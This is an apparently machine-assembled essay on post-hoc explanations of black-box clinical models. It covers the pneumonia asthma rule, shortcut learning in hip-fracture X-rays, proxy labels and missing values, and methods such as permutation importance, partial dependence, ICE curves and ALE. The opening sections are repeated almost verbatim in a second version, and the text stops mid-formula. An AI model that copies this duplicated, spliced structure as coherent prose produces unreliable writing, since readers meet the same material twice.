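# Post-hoc explanations of black-box medical models and what they can show about safety

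## The pneumonia model and what an explanation would have to show

Medical machine-learning models estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying or the chance that an X-ray shows a fracture. Many are black-box models, meaning that nobody can read the learned rule directly because it is spread across the weights of a neural network or hundreds of decision trees. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions that a separate procedure produces after training. It may be a ranking of the patient's findings by influence, a curve of risk against age, or a colour overlay on a scan. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why doctors might want one, including trust, accountability and being able to explain decisions to patients.

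Safety is a narrower and more demanding reason to want explanations. Some patterns, called harmful regularities, hold in the training data but lead to harm when clinicians base care on them. Anyone approving a model for clinical use would want to know whether it relies on any. An often-retold example comes from a 1990s pneumonia project.

### The asthma rule

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to find the pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, most people with a mild case would rather be at home, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The plan was to train models to predict death, then admit the patients at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support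 Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die.

The team had two collections of records. The larger covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, all of them inpatients, of whom about 11% died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, tried eight kinds of model on it and found every error rate within one percentage point of every other. The smaller collection covered 2,287 patients and included people treated at home. There a neural network came out ahead, as Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, reported: it reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method, which adds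 up weighted findings. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (A positive case here was a patient who died, had a severe complication or went to intensive care for a failing heart or lungs.)

Later accounts often quote the gap between 0.86 and 0.77, which probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients. A rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome", scored 0.85, statistically indistinguishable from the network's result.

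A rule learner revealed the problem. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls that the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying of pneumonia. He and his colleagues took the rule to the doctors at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they also thought the pattern was probably real.

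Their explanation was treatment. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, state it flatly: asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In Caruana's own retelling this is what the doctors thought had "probably" happened, and he adds that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account measures how much each cause contributed. Either way the recorded deaths describe asthmatics *as doctors treated them*. The death rate in the records is an average over the kinds of care that people received:

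P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, other care) × P(other care | asthma)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of asthmatics with pneumonia get intensive care, and that 8% of those who get it die, compared with 30% of those who don't. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 30%, or 9.1%. If 11% of other patients die, a model that ranks asthmatics as safer than average is right about the records. But if triage staff send asthmatics home because of that ranking, those patients face the 30% death rate.

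Caruana and colleagues knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable. But they could not find out which other patterns of the same sort it had learned, and they gave this as their reason for not putting it into use. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and might have recommended sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that anybody could change.

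The team inferred that the network had learned the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had; in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure", and the slides of another talk that year, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, say "probably". The inference is a good one, because in the 1997 study the network took all 46 variables as inputs, including asthma, and two simpler methods had found the pattern. But none of these accounts reports the obvious check, which is to give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the predicted risks.

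### What an explanation adds to a test score

In 1997 Cooper and colleagues had already called the network a black box and complained that it was hard to inspect what it had learned or to build medical knowledge into it. In the 2005 study, the team averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, and a doctor could learn nothing about asthma by reading those weights one by one.

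A post-hoc explanation of the model could have been local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction. For a particular asthmatic of 60, it might show that asthma lowered the estimated risk while a fast breathing rate raised it. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a population, and might show that asthma lowers the estimate for nearly everybody. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, point out that local explanations are usually more accurate for the individual case but laborious to read in bulk, and that it is unclear whether many of them can be combined without contradiction. An auditor looking for unexpected patterns would naturally start with the global view, although it can obscure a pattern that affects only a few patients.

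Whichever form it takes, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. A faithful explanation may not look sensible to a person. If a network had learned the asthma rule, a faithful explanation would include it, even though any chest physician would call it absurd. An explanation that left out asthma and listed age, breathing rate and blood pressure would look much more sensible but would hide the danger. Abgrall and colleagues warn that a post-hoc method may imitate a model's predictions while relying on different features.

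Testing the model the usual way, without explanations, would not reveal the asthma problem. Developers normally test on held-out data, meaning patients from the same collection whom they set aside before training. In the 1997 study, the test patients were a random 30% of the 14,199. The asthmatics among them had received the same care and survived at the same rate as those in the training data, so a model that ranks asthmatics as low risk gets them right. Caruana notes in a later set of slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that a model scores better on the test for learning such patterns. If a team removed the asthma effect, the safer model would probably have a slightly lower AUC.

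Counting outcomes among the patients whom the model would have sent home has the same weakness. In the 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues estimated how the network would have performed as a triage aid for 686 test patients. It would have sent 394 home, of whom five (1.3%) had one of the bad outcomes. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The network therefore appears to discharge more patients at no greater risk, but this assumes that the 132 of its 394 who were treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. An asthmatic who recovered because of hospital treatment would be counted as a safe discharge.

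The 1995 and 1997 papers both state the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. In the 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues explain that ideal data will never exist because someone would have to assign severely ill patients to home care at random. The asthma rule added to this general caveat by identifying specific patients for whom the assumption failed, which is roughly what one would hope to get from an explanation.

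The pattern is also correct for some uses. An insurer that wants to know how many of its pneumonia patients will die under the usual care should use a model that counts asthma as protective, because its estimates will be more accurate. But triage staff use the prediction to *choose* the care, and their choice changes the conditions under which the prediction was accurate. Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for. An explanation can therefore show at most what the model does. Judging whether that is harmful requires knowing how doctors treated the patients in the data and what they will do with the prediction.

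### Where harmful regularities come from

A model can learn a misleading pattern for several reasons. One is that treatment changed the outcomes in its training data, which can happen wherever doctors already know which patients are in danger and act on it. Testing the model at a second hospital would do little to expose this problem, since doctors there presumably also treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively.

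Cues from the scanner, the site or the routine of care are different because they can predict the label in the data without bearing on the disease. Such cues are called shortcuts. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on hip X-rays from a collection of about 23,600. One network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Others identified the scanner model from the same images (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, predicted whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Most of these background facts were associated with fracture. A hospital may, for instance, send people who have just fallen to one machine and people with chronic pain to another. So the researchers built a test set in which patients with and without fractures had similar ages, symptoms, scanners and order details.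 On that set the fracture network scored 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing, so most of its apparent skill had come from shortcuts.

When Badgeley and colleagues put another group's hip-fracture network through the same procedure, however, its performance stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer background variables to match on. When a model does use a shortcut, the harm can be subtle. A radiologist who already knows that the patient is old and has fallen will treat the network's "fracture" result as a second opinion, when the network may have inferred much the same facts from the image. The radiologist then counts the same evidence twice. In a simulation of this, combining the network's output with patient data afterwards gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

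Shortcuts can also come from people's habits. Dermatologists sometimes ink the skin around a mole that worries them, and a classifier trained on their photographs can learn to base its score on the ink. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care for which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. That model would start to fail if the pattern of visits changed. They also mention networks for COVID-19 X-rays that relied on the letter marking the patient's right side. A trial at another hospital has a fair chance of exposing such shortcuts, because the machines and habits differ there.

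A third origin is a label that poorly measures what people care about. Suppose a health system wants to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest need, and trains a model to predict next year's costs because it has complete bills but no measure of need. Cost depends on illness, but also on whether a person can get to a doctor and pay. The model will rank very ill patients who receive little care low, even if it predicts cost perfectly. The pneumonia project had a milder version of this problem. Of the 79 bad outcomes in the 2005 test set, 57% involved no death, so a model of mortality alone would have missed most of the outcomes that triage is meant to prevent. Cooper and colleagues widened the label for that reason.

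Missing values can also mislead a model. The database of 14,199 inpatients recorded both normal and missing measurements as zero, so nobody could tell them apart afterwards. Caruana and colleagues found the effects when they fitted a readable additive model to the same records two decades later. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded value fell between 40 and 120. For blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, a zero lowered the predicted risk. They suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well, so a missing result reflects the doctor's judgement. But if a clerk enters a patient before anyone has decided on tests, the model lowers the predicted risk even though no doctor has made that judgement. Such signals may be common. Badgeley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the timing of the order predicted death better than the result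 did for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with mortality.

These origins call for different checks, and explanations help more with some than with others. An attribution (a number for each input's share in a prediction) might well show asthma lowering risk, since asthma is a named column in the data. It cannot show that cost is the wrong label, because every feature in a cost model may influence cost as it should even when the model was built to predict the wrong thing. Explanations are partly useful for missing values. A curve of risk against heart rate shows a strange point at zero, but only someone who knows how the hospital recorded its data can say what the zero means.

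### Finding one pattern and excluding all of them

When someone reports that they have "explained" a clinical model, it is easy to confuse the claim that the model uses pattern P with the claim that it uses no harmful pattern. The two claims need different amounts of evidence.

One good demonstration is enough to support the claim that a network uses the asthma pattern. If the predicted risk falls for many real patients when asthma changes from "no" to "yes" and everything else stays the same, then the model uses asthma to lower risk, whatever we later learn about its other features. A faithful explanation can suggest that the model does this, and the direct comparison can confirm it.

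The claim that the model uses *no* harmful pattern covers every possible pattern. With 46 variables there are 46 single effects, 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, and asthma might have a harmless effect on average while sharply lowering the predicted risk for asthmatics under 40 with a normal temperature. Caruana and colleagues also modelled hospital readmission with 3,956 features per patient, which makes nearly eight million pairs. For an X-ray, the patterns cannot even be listed, because they include any shapes, textures and marks the pixels can form. Even a complete list would not be enough, because somebody would have to recognise which entries are dangerous, and "no kidney test, lower risk" looks reasonable unless the reader considers that a clinician decided against the test.

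The pneumonia data suggest that finding one fault in a model does not rule out others. The rule learner's output was readable, doctors reviewed it, and it revealed the asthma pattern, but it included no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The later additive model showed that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana's talks add heart disease. He assumes that the cause is the same, earlier and more aggressive care, and believes that the network of the 1990s had learned these patterns too. If he is right, a team that repaired the asthma fault and declared the network safe would have sent it into hospitals with at least two other faults of the same kind. The team's refusal to deploy the network looks well judged in hindsight, though the evidence that these patterns were in the network, and not just in the data, remains indirect.

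One objection is that nobody asks this much of other things in medicine. Abgrall and colleagues note that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and that they often cannot explain their own decisions to admit a patient. On this view, a model's inner workings matter less if it performs well enough. But I think the kind of performance matters. The case for a drug rests on trials, in which researchers observe what happens to people who take it. The pneumonia network had only been scored against records of care that it had not influenced.

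## The pneumonia model and what an explanation would have to show

Machine-learning models in medicine estimate things like a patient's risk of dying or the chance that an X-ray shows a fracture. Many are black-box models, which means nobody can read the learned rule directly because it is spread across the weights of a neural network or hundreds of decision trees. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions that a separate procedure produces after training, such as a ranking of the patient's findings by their influence on the prediction, a curve of risk against age, or a colour overlay on a scan. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) discusses several reasons doctors might want one, including trust, accountability and being able to give patients reasons.

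Safety is a narrower and more demanding reason to want an explanation. Some patterns hold in the training data but lead to harm when clinicians base care on them. Whoever approves a model for clinical use would like to know whether it uses any of these harmful regularities. An often retold example comes from a 1990s pneumonia project.

### The asthma rule

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), and people with a mild case are usually more comfortable at home. The plan was to train models to predict death, then admit the patients at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. The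 project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die, according to *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995).

The team had two collections of records. The larger covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, all of them inpatients, of whom about 11% died. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, tried eight kinds of model on it and found every error rate within one percentage point of every other. The smaller collection covered 2,287 patients and included people whom doctors had treated at home. There a neural network came out ahead. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for it, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method, which adds up weighted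 findings. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (A positive case here was a patient who died, had a severe complication, or went to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock.)

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients. A rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome", scored 0.85, which is statistically indistinguishable from the network's result.

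In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, recalls that the problem emerged one night when a rule learner learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying of pneumonia. He and his colleagues took the rule to the doctors at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real.

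Their explanation was treatment. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, state it flatly: asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. In Caruana's own retelling this is what the doctors thought had "probably" happened, and he adds that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account measures how much each cause contributed. Either way, the recorded deaths describe asthmatics *as doctors treated them*. The death rate in the records is an average over the kinds of care that people received:

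P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, other care) × P(other care | asthma)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of asthmatics with pneumonia die with intensive care and 30% die without it, and that 95% receive intensive care. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 30%, or 9.1%. If 11% of other patients die, a model that ranks asthmatics as safer than average describes the records correctly. But if triage staff send asthmatics home because of that ranking, those patients face a 30% risk of death.

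Caruana and colleagues knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable. They still did not put the network into use, because they could not find out which other patterns of the same sort it had learned. Their example was pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and its predictions would have kept those women out of hospital. The project went forward with logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as one visible weight that anybody could change.

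The team inferred that the network had learned the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had. In 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure", and in his slides for another talk that year, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, he wrote "probably". The inference is a good one, because the network in the 1997 study took all 46 variables as inputs, including asthma, and two simpler methods had found the pattern. But none of these accounts includes the obvious check, which is to give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two risks.

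### What an explanation adds to a test score

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues called the network a black box and noted that what it had learned was hard to inspect. The 2005 study averaged the predictions of ten networks, each with 15,104 weights. A doctor reading those weights one by one would learn nothing about how the networks treated asthma.

A post-hoc explanation could have addressed the question locally or globally. A local explanation concerns one prediction. For a particular asthmatic of 60, it might show that asthma lowered the estimated risk while a fast breathing rate raised it. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a population, and might show that asthma lowers the estimate for nearly everybody. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that local explanations are usually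 more accurate for the individual case but take a lot of effort to read in bulk, and that it is unclear whether many of them can be combined without contradiction. An auditor looking for unexpected patterns would naturally start with a global explanation, although it can obscure a pattern that affects only a few patients.

Whichever form it takes, the explanation has to be faithful, which means it has to match what the model computes. A faithful explanation may not look sensible to a person. If a network had learned the asthma rule, a faithful explanation would include that rule, which any chest physician would call absurd. An explanation that left out asthma and listed age, breathing rate and blood pressure would look much better but would hide the danger. Abgrall and colleagues warn that a post-hoc method may reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different features from the model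 itself.

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, meaning patients from the same collection whom they set aside before training. Without an explanation, this test would not reveal the asthma problem. In the 1997 study, the test patients were a random 30% of the 14,199. Asthmatics in both the training and test groups had received the same kind of care, with the same good results, so a model that ranks them as low risk gets the test patients right. Caruana says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model is rewarded with a high test score for learning such patterns. A team that removed the asthma effect and compared AUCs before and after would probably see the safer model do slightly worse.

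Counting outcomes among the patients whom the model would have sent home has the same weakness. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues calculated how the network would have performed as a triage aid on 686 test patients. It would have sent 394 of them home, of whom five (1.3%) had one of the bad outcomes. Doctors had sent 280 home, of whom five (1.8%) did. By these figures the network would discharge more people at no greater risk, but this assumes that the 132 of the 394 who had been in hospital would have done equally well at home. The calculation would count an asthmatic who recovered because of hospital treatment as a safe discharge.

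Ambrosino and colleagues in 1995 and Cooper and colleagues in 1997 both stated the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues also explained that ideal data will never exist, because collecting them would require randomly assigning severely ill patients to home care. The team had therefore acknowledged the general caveat, and the asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom the assumption failed. Identifying such a group is roughly what one would hope to get from an explanation.

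An insurer that wants to know how many of its pneumonia patients will die under the usual care should use a model that counts asthma as protective, because its estimates will be better. A triage desk, however, uses the prediction to choose the care. If it gives patients with asthma less care because their predicted risk is low, the prediction no longer holds. Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on what people will use it for. An explanation can therefore show at most what the model does. Judging whether that is harmful requires knowing how doctors treated the patients in the data and what they will do with the predictions.

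### Where harmful regularities come from

One of several ways a model can learn a misleading pattern is from outcomes that treatment has already improved. This can happen wherever doctors know which patients are in danger and act on it. Testing the model at a second hospital would do little to reveal the problem, since doctors there presumably also treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data without bearing on the disease. Such cues can come from the scanner, the site or the routine of care. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used about 23,600 hip X-rays. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images they could also predict which model of scanner had taken the picture (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, whether a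 doctor had ordered it as a priority (0.79). Most of these background facts were associated with fracture. A hospital may, for instance, send people who have just fallen to one machine and people with chronic pain to another. So the researchers built a test set in which patients with and without fractures had similar ages, symptoms, scanners and order details. On that set the fracture network scored 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), no better than guessing, which showed that its earlier performance had come mainly from the background facts.

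Another group's hip-fracture network did not fail this way. When Badgeley and colleagues put it through the same procedure, it held at 0.99, although they had fewer background variables to match on. A network that does rely on such variables can do subtle harm by leading a radiologist to count the same evidence twice. A radiologist who already knows that the patient is old and has fallen will take the output "fracture" as a second opinion, when it may rest on much the same facts. In a simulation of this, combining the network's output with patient data after the fact gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

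Some shortcuts come from human habits rather than machines. Dermatologists sometimes ink the skin around a mole that worries them, and a classifier trained on their photographs can learn to base its score on the ink. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor, so the model could go wrong if the pattern of visits changed. They also mention networks for COVID-19 X-rays that relied on the letter marking the patient's right side. Testing a model at another hospital has a fair chance of exposing such shortcuts, because machines and habits differ there.

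Sometimes the problem is that the label is a poor proxy for what people care about. A health system that wants to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest need might train a model to predict next year's costs, because it has complete bills but no measure of need. Cost depends on illness, but also on whether a person can get to a doctor and pay. Very ill patients who receive little care will cost little, so the model will rank them low even if it predicts cost perfectly. The pneumonia project faced a milder version of this problem. Of the 79 bad outcomes in the 2005 test set, 57% involved no death, so a model that predicted only mortality would have targeted less than half of the outcomes that triage staff want to prevent.

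Missing values can also distort a model's predictions. The database of 14,199 inpatients recorded both normal and missing measurements as zero, so nobody could tell them apart. Caruana and colleagues saw the effects two decades later, when they fitted a readable additive model to the same records. Heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and the records contained no values between 40 and 120. For blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, a zero lowered the predicted risk, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. A missing result therefore reflected a doctor's judgement. It no longer does when a clerk enters a patient before anyone has decided on tests, and the model then scores an unexamined patient as a healthy one. Such signals may be common. Badgeley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the timing of the order predicted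 death better than the result did for 68% of the laboratory tests associated with mortality.

Explanations are more useful against some of these problems than others. An attribution (a number for each input's share in a prediction) might well show asthma lowering risk, since asthma is a named column in the data. It cannot show that cost is the wrong label, because every feature in a cost model may influence cost just as it should even though the model was built to predict the wrong thing. With missing values, a curve of risk against heart rate shows a strange point at zero, but only someone who knows how the hospital recorded its data can say what the zero means.

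### Finding one pattern and excluding all of them

When someone reports having "explained" a clinical model, the claim that the model uses a particular pattern is easy to confuse with the claim that it uses no harmful pattern. The two claims need very different amounts of evidence.

One good demonstration is enough to support the claim that a network uses the asthma pattern. If the model's predicted risk falls for many real patients when we change asthma from "no" to "yes" and keep everything else the same, then the model uses asthma to lower risk, whatever we later learn about its other features. A faithful explanation can point to this behavior, and the direct comparison can confirm it.

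To show that the model uses *no* harmful pattern, an explanation would have to cover every pattern the model could use. With 46 variables, there are 46 single effects, 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. The triples matter because the model's asthma effect might be harmless on average but sharply lower the predicted risk for asthmatics under 40 with a normal temperature. Caruana and colleagues also modelled hospital readmission with 3,956 features per patient, which makes nearly eight million pairs. For an X-ray, nobody could list the patterns, because they include any shapes, textures and marks the pixels can form. Even with a complete list, someone would have to recognise which patterns are dangerous, and "no kidney test, lower risk" looks reasonable unless the reviewer asks who decided against the test.

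The pneumonia data suggest that finding one fault in a model may leave others undetected. The rule learner was readable, and doctors discussed its output. It exposed the asthma pattern but produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The later additive model showed that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana adds heart disease. He assumes that the cause is the same, earlier and more aggressive care, and believes that the 1990s network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. If he is right, a team that had found the asthma rule, repaired the network and declared it safe would have sent it into hospitals with at least two more faults of the same kind. The decision not to use the network looks well judged in hindsight, although there is only indirect evidence that the network had learned these patterns from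 the data.

One can argue that a model's inner workings matter less if it performs well enough, but that depends on the kind of performance. Medicine does not always demand a full explanation. Abgrall and colleagues note that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and that intuition enters into their decisions to admit patients. The case for a drug, however, rests on trials, in which researchers observe what happens to people who take it. The pneumonia team had only scored its network against records of care that the network had not influenced.

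In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the decision aid and comparing how their patients fared. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which access to a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Such a trial can detect harm without anyone identifying the pattern behind it, which no explanation can do, but it can miss harm to small groups. If only a handful of the 1,743 patients were pregnant, a model that sent pregnant women home could have harmed several of them with little effect on the average outcome.

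An auditor who has neither a trial nor a complete list can still defend the more modest claim that, for each named pattern, changing the feature moves the predicted risk in this population by less than a stated amount. The named patterns could include asthma, pregnancy and chest pain, though nobody on the project in the 1990s had a reason to include chest pain.

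## How each variable changes a model's predictions overall

Nobody reported testing the pneumonia network on the same patient with and without asthma, though this check is quick for one patient and one variable. Global explanation methods for models built on patient records repeat such checks across many patients and variables, then condense the results into a score, a curve or a small readable model. Condensing makes the results easier to read but can hide a harmful pattern. Most of these methods only require running the model, so they work on both neural networks and ensembles of trees.

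### Ranking variables by shuffling them

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of patients, shuffles one column of the records so that each patient receives some other patient's value, and measures the error again:

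importance of variable j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original records

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, that 5% of those 100 die compared with 11% of the other 900, and that a model has learned exactly these two rates. Shuffling the asthma values removes the diagnosis from about 90 patients and gives it to about 90 others, which changes each of their predicted risks by six percentage points. If the analyst measures error as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), the average error rises from 0.0929 to 0.0935, or by 0.7%. In a model with dozens of other inputs, asthma would probably rank low, because it affects few patients and most of the error comes from not knowing who will die. The importance score also has no sign, so even a high rank would not show that asthma *lowers*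 the predicted risk.

The ranking of variables can be unstable. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, recommend recomputing it on random subsets of the data and retraining the model several times from different random starting points to see how much each variable's rank changes. They also warn that vital signs are so interrelated that two methods may rank different variables first while indicating the same problem, such as respiratory deterioration.

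### Setting one variable to the same value for everybody

Partial dependence shows the direction of an effect. The analyst sets one variable to a chosen value for every patient, leaves everything else as recorded, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for each value gives a curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(patient i with variable j set to v)

Here f is the model's prediction and N is the number of patients. In the example above, setting asthma to "no" for all 1,000 patients gives an average prediction of 11%, and setting it to "yes" gives 5%. The plot falls by six percentage points, and a chest physician who saw it would immediately object. This kind of plot is about as good as an explanation can be when a variable affects every patient's prediction in the same way.

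The average can also hide a pattern completely. Suppose that, in a second model, asthma raises the predicted risk from 8% to 14% for younger patients and lowers it from 14% to 8% for an equal number of older patients. The average is 11% with or without asthma, so the partial dependence plot is flat, even though triage staff who followed this model would send older patients with asthma home.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid the averaging by drawing one line per patient. The partial dependence curve is the mean of these lines. In this example, half the lines would rise and half would fall, crossing in the middle. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues introduced ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) and found a real case of opposite effects cancelling out in a depression trial. They trained an ensemble of trees on 156 patients who had received either cognitive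 therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, using treatment and 37 background variables to predict symptoms after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the prediction by anything from −3 to +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale, almost a fifth of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

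With so few patients, the lines could have crossed because the model had learned noise. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 data sets in which treatment had the same effect on everybody, trained a model on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. The real plot stood out, which would happen by chance one time in 20. An auditor may care less about this test than a researcher, because any noise the model has learned still affects its predictions.

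Crossing lines show that some other variable matters but not which one. Goldstein and colleagues identified theirs, marital status, by colouring the lines. An auditor could instead plot the variables two or three at a time. At one minute per plot, the 1,035 pairs in the pneumonia data would take 17 hours, and the 15,180 triples would take more than six working weeks.

A program can first rank the pairs of variables. When Caruana and colleagues fitted their readable additive model to the pneumonia records, their software ranked all 1,035 pairs and kept ten. They chose the number ten by testing predictive accuracy. This is sensible for building an accurate model, but for a safety check it has the same weakness as permutation importance, because an interaction that endangers a few dozen patients may add too little accuracy to be kept.

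### Patients who could not exist

All the methods so far change one variable and leave the others alone, which produces unrealistic patients when variables are related. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both pregnancy and sex. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the analyst evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. A partial dependence plot has the same problem, because it sets pregnancy to "yes" for every man in the data. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's output for them reflects how the algorithm extrapolates.

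Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten variables, with known weights, and gave two of the variables a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks predicted the outcome well enough, but permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three variables with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. A linear model, which extends its rule in a straight line, gave the right ranking. With weak correlation, the error disappeared as the sample grew, so the problem mainly affects strongly correlated variables, which are common in medical records.

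The errors can be enormous. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained three models on a standard set of house prices. In a regression with interaction terms, ordinary shuffling gave one variable an importance of about 220, the highest of all. They then restricted the shuffling. They predicted the variable from the others, shuffled only the part that the prediction missed, and added it back, so that the altered records stayed close to real ones. The importance fell to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was hardly affected, which is awkward, since forests did badly in the simulation. The size of the error evidently depends on the model and the data. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of predictions before and after shuffling, because wild values are a sign that the model is extrapolating.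 (Shapley values, a way of explaining single predictions, can suffer from the same problem.)

Restricted shuffling can greatly underestimate variables that are highly correlated, because it measures only what a variable adds to the others, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). In the simulated example, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the correct score for each correlated variable drops from 0.167 to 0.033 on this definition, although the variable's weight in the formula is unchanged. If a model relies on both creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, two blood tests of kidney function, both might get low scores because each can stand in for the other. An auditor might then conclude that the model makes little use of kidney function. Ordinary shuffling may instead rank such variables too high, but this is usually the less serious error when looking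 for hazards, because it only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) reduce the problem for curves by making only small changes. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed the method, which has four steps:

1. Divide the range of the variable into intervals, usually with equal numbers of patients in each.
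2. For each patient, predict the risk with the variable at the upper and the lower end of that patient's own interval, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one of interest, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

As a formula:

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rest of patient i) − f(zₖ₋₁, rest of patient i)] − constant

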